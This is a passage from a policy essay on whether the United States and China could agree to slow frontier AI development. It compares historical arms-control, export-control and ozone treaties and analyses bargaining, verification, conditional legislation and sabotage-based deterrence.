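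The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated as rough equals, after a decade in which each had become able to destroy the other. No comparable threat of mutual destruction yet pushes the United States and China to limit AI. Chinese officials may also dislike the comparison. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that when he mentioned US-Soviet nuclear cooperation at a meeting in Beijing in 2026, the answer was "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

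### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological weapons. The United States had little leverage in the negotiations, because Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

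The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research while developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not disprove this for more than a decade. The programme became known mainly because people disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some former Soviet officials said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too.

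A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so satellites were of little use. Automated AI research would pose the same problem for inspectors, but large training runs would be easier to detect than anything Biopreparat did.

### Nuclear non-proliferation and the suppliers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The main sponsors' leverage came from the reactors and fuel they could supply and the military protection they offered allies.

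India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, and the group grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part from the start. It was still the main target of CoCom's export controls, but like the United States, it did not want more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

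Nuclear export controls and inspections slowed some countries but did not stop them all. France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan in 1978, after American pressure. Pakistan used stolen European designs to enrich uranium instead and tested its first bombs in 1998. In Iraq, inspectors visited only the sites that the government declared until the 1991 Gulf War, after which they discovered a large secret nuclear programme. Inspectors later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

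In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear suppliers' export controls helped keep the number down, but so did American protection, which persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan that they did not need their own bombs.

The treaty limited countries without nuclear weapons much more than those that already had them. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, and the treaty's duty to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. A similar AI agreement would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while working together to keep dangerous capabilities from others. The two governments might find that easier than limiting each other, but it would not slow frontier development. Peaceful and dangerous uses would also be harder to separate than they are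 with nuclear technology. A power reactor can run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, but the chips that run an office assistant can also train a more dangerous model.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries adopted similar bans. American producers then faced the prospect of stricter rules at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits. It believed it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

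The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It gave poorer countries ten more years, and a fund set up in 1990 helped them pay. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this rule gave countries more reason to join as membership grew, because a country outside could still sell to other non-members when there were many of them, but would lose both suppliers and customers once most had joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created, and every country eventually joined.

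Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. Within five years, they had replaced the original 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, as the science became more alarming and substitutes improved. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

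The sequence is encouraging for people who want to start with domestic law, because national bans gave companies a reason to support a treaty and the trade rule gave other countries a reason to join. But cutting CFCs was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer cancers, even if no other country cut CFCs. DuPont could also replace CFCs with a new product, while AI developers have no safe substitute that does everything a more capable model would do.

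### When biologists paused their own research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The signatories had no legal power, but researchers generally complied. The signatories included leaders of the field, and the US National Academy of Sciences supported them.

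About 150 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous, and recommended postponing the riskiest ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines. A university that ignored them could lose its funding. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

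The pause worked in a small community whose members depended on the same few funders and had almost no products to sell. Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, did not open until April 1976. Frontier AI companies face much stronger commercial pressure, which may explain why Anthropic's delay was short and why its rivals did not immediately copy it. Scientists' self-restraint also did not stop a secret state programme. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was planning to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

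### Delay, agreement and durability

| Case | Who had to accept limits | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | The Soviet bloc | Customs and intelligence | Some delay, of unknown length |
| Encryption controls, to 2000 | Foreign buyers, and in practice many Americans | Hardly at all once code was public | Effective for about 40 years, then rapid collapse |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Everyone | Inspectors | No agreement |
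| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936 | All five signatories, unequally | Counting ships | Fewer battleships, until Japan rejected its rank |
| Missile launcher freeze, 1972 | Both superpowers | Satellites | Launchers limited, warheads multiplied |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002 | Both superpowers | Satellites | Lasted 30 years with one serious breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | All members | No inspections | Secret Soviet violation for nearly two decades |
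| Non-proliferation treaty and suppliers, from 1970 | Mainly countries without the bomb | Inspectors | Nine nuclear powers, fewer than Kennedy feared |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Everyone, poorer countries later | Trade records and air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1976 | Researchers | Colleagues and funders | Government guidelines |

Controls delayed a rival when few suppliers made a physical product and the rival could not easily make or replace it. They failed fastest when people could copy the product. Today's chip controls resemble the successful cases in this respect, at least while China is short of advanced memory. Denying technology to a rival superpower did not make it agree to limit itself in any of these cases. The superpowers accepted limits when each could give up something expensive that the other feared, such as a fleet of battleships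 or a missile defence. Trade restrictions helped bring smaller or poorer countries into the nuclear and ozone agreements, which also offered them something in return.

The agreements that lasted longest with few serious breaches were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Outsiders could detect violations of both without the violator's permission, and the main parties wanted to keep each agreement for decades. Agreements with unequal terms can also last, since most countries still accept second-class status in the non-proliferation treaty. But Japan, a rising power that could build its own fleet, accepted a lower limit on its navy for only 14 years, and China's position is much more like Japan's than like that of those countries.

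These patterns rest on ten cases, which is too few to establish a rule. Even if agreements whose limits others can easily count succeeded only half the time, three such agreements would all succeed one time in eight by chance. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers signed several of the agreements within a few years of each other. Finally, historians have written much less about embargoes that drew little notice or talks that ended before anyone drafted a text, so a list of well-known examples probably gives a distorted picture of how often each approach works.

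## Can restrictions be traded for restraint?

China wants the United States to lift its chip controls, and American advocates of pacing want China to slow down. In principle, the two governments could trade one for the other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten tighter limits on China's access to chips as leverage for an agreement that restrains both countries.

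Goldstein and Salib had earlier relied on persuasion. In March 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* called for international collaboration. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* proposed that both governments back a single leading laboratory. Their 2026 proposal still aims at cooperation but adds a penalty for refusing.

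### How a threat changes a bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the benefits of a deal. Each party's gain is how much better off it would be than with no deal, and the two choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. If they can divide the benefits in any proportion, they split the total gain equally.

Suppose a pacing agreement is worth 100 in total to the United States and China. Without one, the United States gets 40 and China gets 20. The agreement adds 40, which the two countries split equally, so the United States gets 60 and China gets 40. Now suppose that, if talks failed, tighter chip controls would reduce the United States' payoff by 2 and China's by 10.

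| | No deal: US, China | Gain from a deal | Deal: US, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | 40, 20 | 40 | 60, 40 |
| Tighter controls | 38, 10 | 52 | 64, 36 |
| Tighter controls, but China makes more of its own chips | 38, 18 | 44 | 60, 40 |

The American share is always 50 plus half the difference between the two no-deal outcomes. A threat therefore improves the American share only if carrying it out would hurt China more than the United States. In the last row, it would hurt both countries equally, so the United States gains nothing from the threat, and if the talks fail it is worse off than it would have been without the threat.

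*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) applies the same method to trade coercion. In its model, the concession a country makes equals half the difference between the political pressure on it and the pressure on the country coercing it. With pressures of 10 and 2, the concession is 4, as in the second row. But the model also includes a social norm against giving in, which lets a country endure some shortages before its leaders feel any pressure. If that norm offset 8 of the 10 units of pressure on China, the concession would fall to zero.

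A threat can also decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose verification were so expensive that the agreement was worth only 55. Under the present controls, the two countries get a combined 60 without a deal, so no division of 55 could satisfy both. Tighter controls would reduce that total to 48, making a deal possible. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about second place. If China can reasonably hope to catch up, it has little reason to accept a freeze, and the United States would have to offer better terms or make that hope less realistic.

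The threat's value depends on Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group estimated what the ratio of US compute to Chinese companies' compute would be under two American policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

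Strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but less than doubles it if production grows quickly. The United States would therefore do better to use the threat of strict enforcement in the next year or two than to save it.

### What the example leaves out

In Nash's model the parties always reach the deal. In real talks, a threat may cause the other side to walk out. The threat in the example raises the American share from 60 to 64, but if the talks fail the United States gets only 38. If p is the extra chance of failure that the threat creates, it pays only when

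64(1 − p) + 38p > 60,

or when p is below about 15 percent.

The example also leaves out status. China gains 26 from the deal in the second row, but its leaders might still refuse if they thought giving in to a public threat would humiliate them. Japan's navy resented the ratio it accepted in 1922 partly for this reason.

Finally, each country has to guess what the other wants. Chinese leaders might take a threat of tighter controls as proof that the United States intends to hold China back whatever China does. If China is not yet racing towards superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests, the threat could also provoke the race it was meant to end. Sun (2026) similarly argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that shortages help drive Chinese companies to acquire AI capabilities by other means, so tighter controls strengthen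 the incentives they are meant to weaken.

### Keeping the controls and talking anyway

Amodei would not trade the controls at all. In November he again recommended coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, defends a similar policy in Townhall. He wants the United States to tighten its controls and compete without restraint on chips, models and standards, while cooperating with China to prevent the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. Beall argues that the two countries can cooperate on these dangers without trusting each other, because a dangerous system built by a company in either country would threaten both.

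Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's version when he published it in September. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed but proposed to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

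The history of the controls makes this suspicion harder to dispel. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, and to how China gradually became the main target. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Americans use "safety" and "containment" to mean the same policy.

Still, the objections may not be permanent. The head of China's Ministry of State Security accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder others (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026), but he has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the rejection reflects geopolitics, and that China may change its mind when its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer,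 *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). Beall reports that the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met complained about the controls but then asked to discuss managed risk.

The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel in September while most of the controls remained in force. This shows that China will cooperate on some things without relief from the controls, but it is much less likely to slow its companies without it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, pointed out that a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. Controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow its progress, but they give it no reason to restrain its companies.

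### Offering to relax the controls for restraint

The United States could give China a reason to limit its AI developers by licensing more chip exports, or allowing more remote access to chips, for as long as China enforced a verified limit. The two countries already traded restrictions in the 2025 truce, when China suspended new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. But those were trade restrictions that each government could restore at any time, and neither had to limit its own technology companies.

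The Chinese statements about Amodei's essay objected to the controls without saying what China would limit if the United States lifted them. China has already turned away Nvidia's H20, so it might ask for chipmaking machines instead. Those would be a more attractive offer, but China could use them to make its own chips, which the United States could not withhold, and the United States would have used up most of its leverage on one agreement.

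American policy has also reduced what China must give up to get chips. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the Trump administration's dealmaking contradicts its promise of strict controls. If China can get better chips by letting the US government take a share of the revenue, or by easing a trade dispute, it has little reason to accept limits on its AI companies in return. For an exchange of chips for limits to work, the United States would have to refuse these easier deals.

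### Relaxing the controls first

The United States could also ease some controls without a deal and invite China to respond. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement probably helped the treaty along rather than caused it, because the three countries had been negotiating for years. Each could also easily detect the others' atmospheric tests.

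The approval of H200 sales in December 2025 had the effect of such a concession, though that was not its purpose. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours strict controls, noted that Chinese authorities would reportedly limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidies. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had received little in return for chips that China did not want. When the administration allowed H20 sales, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had warned that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with China's drive for self-reliance.

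This is only weak evidence about what a real peace offering would achieve, because the United States asked for money and did not ask China to slow AI development. It does suggest China would not give up its own chip industry in return for easier access to Nvidia's products. Lee says both countries want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", and a licence that Washington can cancel leaves that chokepoint in place.

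Relaxing restrictions first can also make it harder to apply pressure later. By the end of 2025, the administration was holding off on new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A small concession that expires on a fixed date unless China responds would reduce this risk, because the United States could let it lapse without taking a new hostile step.

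### Why each side would doubt the other's promise

Even if the two governments agreed on terms, each would have to believe that the other would keep them. The political scientist James Fearon called this the commitment problem in a 1995 article on why states fight costly wars when a settlement could leave both better off. Sometimes one side will later have a reason to break the settlement, and no higher authority can stop it, so the other side anticipates this and refuses to sign.

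China would have to believe that the United States would lift the controls and keep them lifted, even under a new president. The United States also has reasons for the controls that a pacing agreement would not remove, such as denying chips to the Chinese military. It would have to believe that Chinese restraint would continue after the chips arrived, because it could not take them back and China could use them to break the agreement.

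NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies comply. This is a judgement about Chinese intentions, which nobody can verify, but NIPP is right that enforcement would be easier to see in the United States. NIPP also thinks China wants limits because it is behind, whereas Goldstein and Salib think China will reject limits that keep it behind. Both can be true, because an equal cap on compute would hold back the American leaders first, while a freeze would preserve their lead.

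Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model to estimate how much time a country would have to react to cheating. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader paused. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own development within that year.

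If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Trading chips for restraint therefore makes the restraint harder to enforce, and the United States would need better verification before it delivered many chips.

The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. After two years, a cheating follower would need less than six months to catch up, even though the gap in capability had not changed. The necessary monitoring eventually costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.

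| Assumption | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan assumes the payoffs and costs, so the durations in months are only illustrative. But the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed, from 2035 to 2040, is far longer than any of them. The model suggests a pause that long would need a limit on new data centres or much cheaper verification. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout the model, so the countries could fail to cooperate even while an agreement was workable.

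### Exchanging a little at a time

The two countries could reduce the commitment problem by making many small exchanges. Suppose that in each round the United States first allows access worth 3 to China, and China then restrains its developers at a cost of 2. If China cheats, it saves 2 but receives nothing in later rounds. If it complies, it can expect a net gain of 1 in every later round. Let δ again be the weight a party gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. China complies when

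δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means that δ must be at least two-thirds.

A government that gave next year's payoff 60 percent of the weight of this year's would cheat if each round lasted a year. With quarterly rounds, it would give the next round's payoff about 88 percent of the weight of the current one's, and would comply. Short rounds also limit what the United States loses if it is wrong. The exchange should have no fixed final round, because China would have no reason to comply in that round, and each side could then expect the other to stop complying even earlier.

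Remote access suits such an exchange better than chip sales do. If Chinese companies rented compute from American cloud companies, as in Rhodium Group's looser scenario, the United States could cut them off within a day. The cloud companies could also see how much compute each customer used. China would probably dislike both features. It might accept rented compute as an addition to its own supply, but is unlikely to accept it as a replacement.

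Like agreements between companies, small exchanges would break down if one side expected cheating to win it a permanent lead.

### What each government could get accepted at home

An agreement also needs support inside each country. In 1988, Robert Putnam, another political scientist, described international negotiations as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other abroad and with legislators, officials and interest groups at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

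In the bargaining example with tighter controls, any division that gives the United States more than 38 and China more than 10 is better for both than no deal. Suppose Congress would reject anything below 70. American negotiators could then truthfully say they had no authority to accept less, and China might settle for 30. But if Chinese leaders could not defend less than 35 at home, the two countries would need a total of 105 and have only 100 to divide. The talks would fail even though many agreements would have benefited both.

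Schelling had made the same point about commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who cannot make a concession has an advantage, as long as the other side knows this and can still make concessions itself.

Congress may soon limit the president's power to relax export controls. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Permanent controls would leave the president nothing to trade, but a law could describe the restraint required of China and relax specified controls once China had shown it. That would make both the threat to keep the controls and the promise to relax them more credible.

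Such laws can still fail if they are too public or too slow to change. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Soviet leaders had quietly been letting more Jews leave, but they would not submit to an open demand. They rejected the trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from nearly 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Congress kept the amendment in force against Russia until 2012, long after Russia had stopped restricting emigration, although presidents had for years prevented it from affecting trade. A Chinese negotiator who knew this history would want any relief to be automatic.

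China has domestic interests to satisfy too. Huawei and other chipmakers have gained customers because of the American controls, and officials have staked large sums on self-reliance. Both groups would lose if an agreement brought Nvidia back. Chinese AI developers would gain from better chips but would have to accept the limit on their work.

### A law that waits for the other country

Congress could also pass a limit on American development that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. Such a law might work as follows:

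1. Congress writes the whole limit in advance, for example a 90-day wait before a company may use a new model to improve future ones.
2. The law names the evidence that would show that China has adopted and is enforcing an equivalent limit.
3. When a designated agency finds that this evidence exists, the limit binds American companies automatically.
4. The agency reviews its finding every few months. If China stops complying or refuses inspection, the limit lapses.

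The law could pair the limit with chip access that begins and ends on the same dates.

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, a credible law of this kind changes China's options. China can no longer get 4 by racing while the United States holds back. It can get 3 from mutual restraint or 2 from mutual racing, so it does better to hold back. This works only if the agency detects cheating before the cheater gains much from it, so the monitoring problem remains.

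American law already allows such conditions. The Tariff Act of 1890 let some goods in duty-free but required the president to impose duties on them if he found that the exporting country treated American products unfairly. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had set the policy and the president only had to establish a fact.

Disagreement over whether China's limit is equivalent could keep the American limit from ever taking effect. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target. An American agency under political pressure could find that no Chinese rule was good enough, especially if China imposed its limit through unpublished orders. Until the agency accepted a Chinese rule, a wholly conditional law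 would slow nobody. Congress could avoid part of this problem by immediately requiring a wait short enough to preserve the American lead, and making only a longer wait conditional on China.

### Sabotage as another way to enforce restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could hold the race back. A state, they argue, would sabotage a rival's AI project before it let the rival gain complete dominance. It might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from rushing ahead. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after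 mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

In the first payoff table, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage would leave the racer with 1, a country does better to hold back when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above one third. This theory requires no treaty or inspector, provided that rivals can see a dangerous project in time and stop it.

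Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival was close to a decisive system, because automated research can look like ordinary commercial use. They also argue that sabotage might not delay a rival for long, since a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and resume work in another data centre. The fear of sabotage also gives every country a reason to hide and protect its projects.

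The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence, and has more reason to strike early than to wait. An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, perhaps over a project that was never close to superintelligence. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and share more information about their projects.

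In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes its own development. Resuming is less dangerous than sabotage and does not require access to the rival's computers, but it restarts the race. Cutting off rented compute is also quick and reversible. A ban on new chip sales would often come too late, because a country that could catch up in a few months would do it with the chips it already had.

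Even so, the possibility of sabotage may make an agreement more attractive. In the example with tighter controls, if it lowered each country's no-deal outcome by 10, to 28 and 0, they would still divide the agreement 64 to 36, but their combined gain from reaching it would rise from 52 to 72. Both would also have more reason to accept inspectors who could show that neither was close to a system worth attacking.
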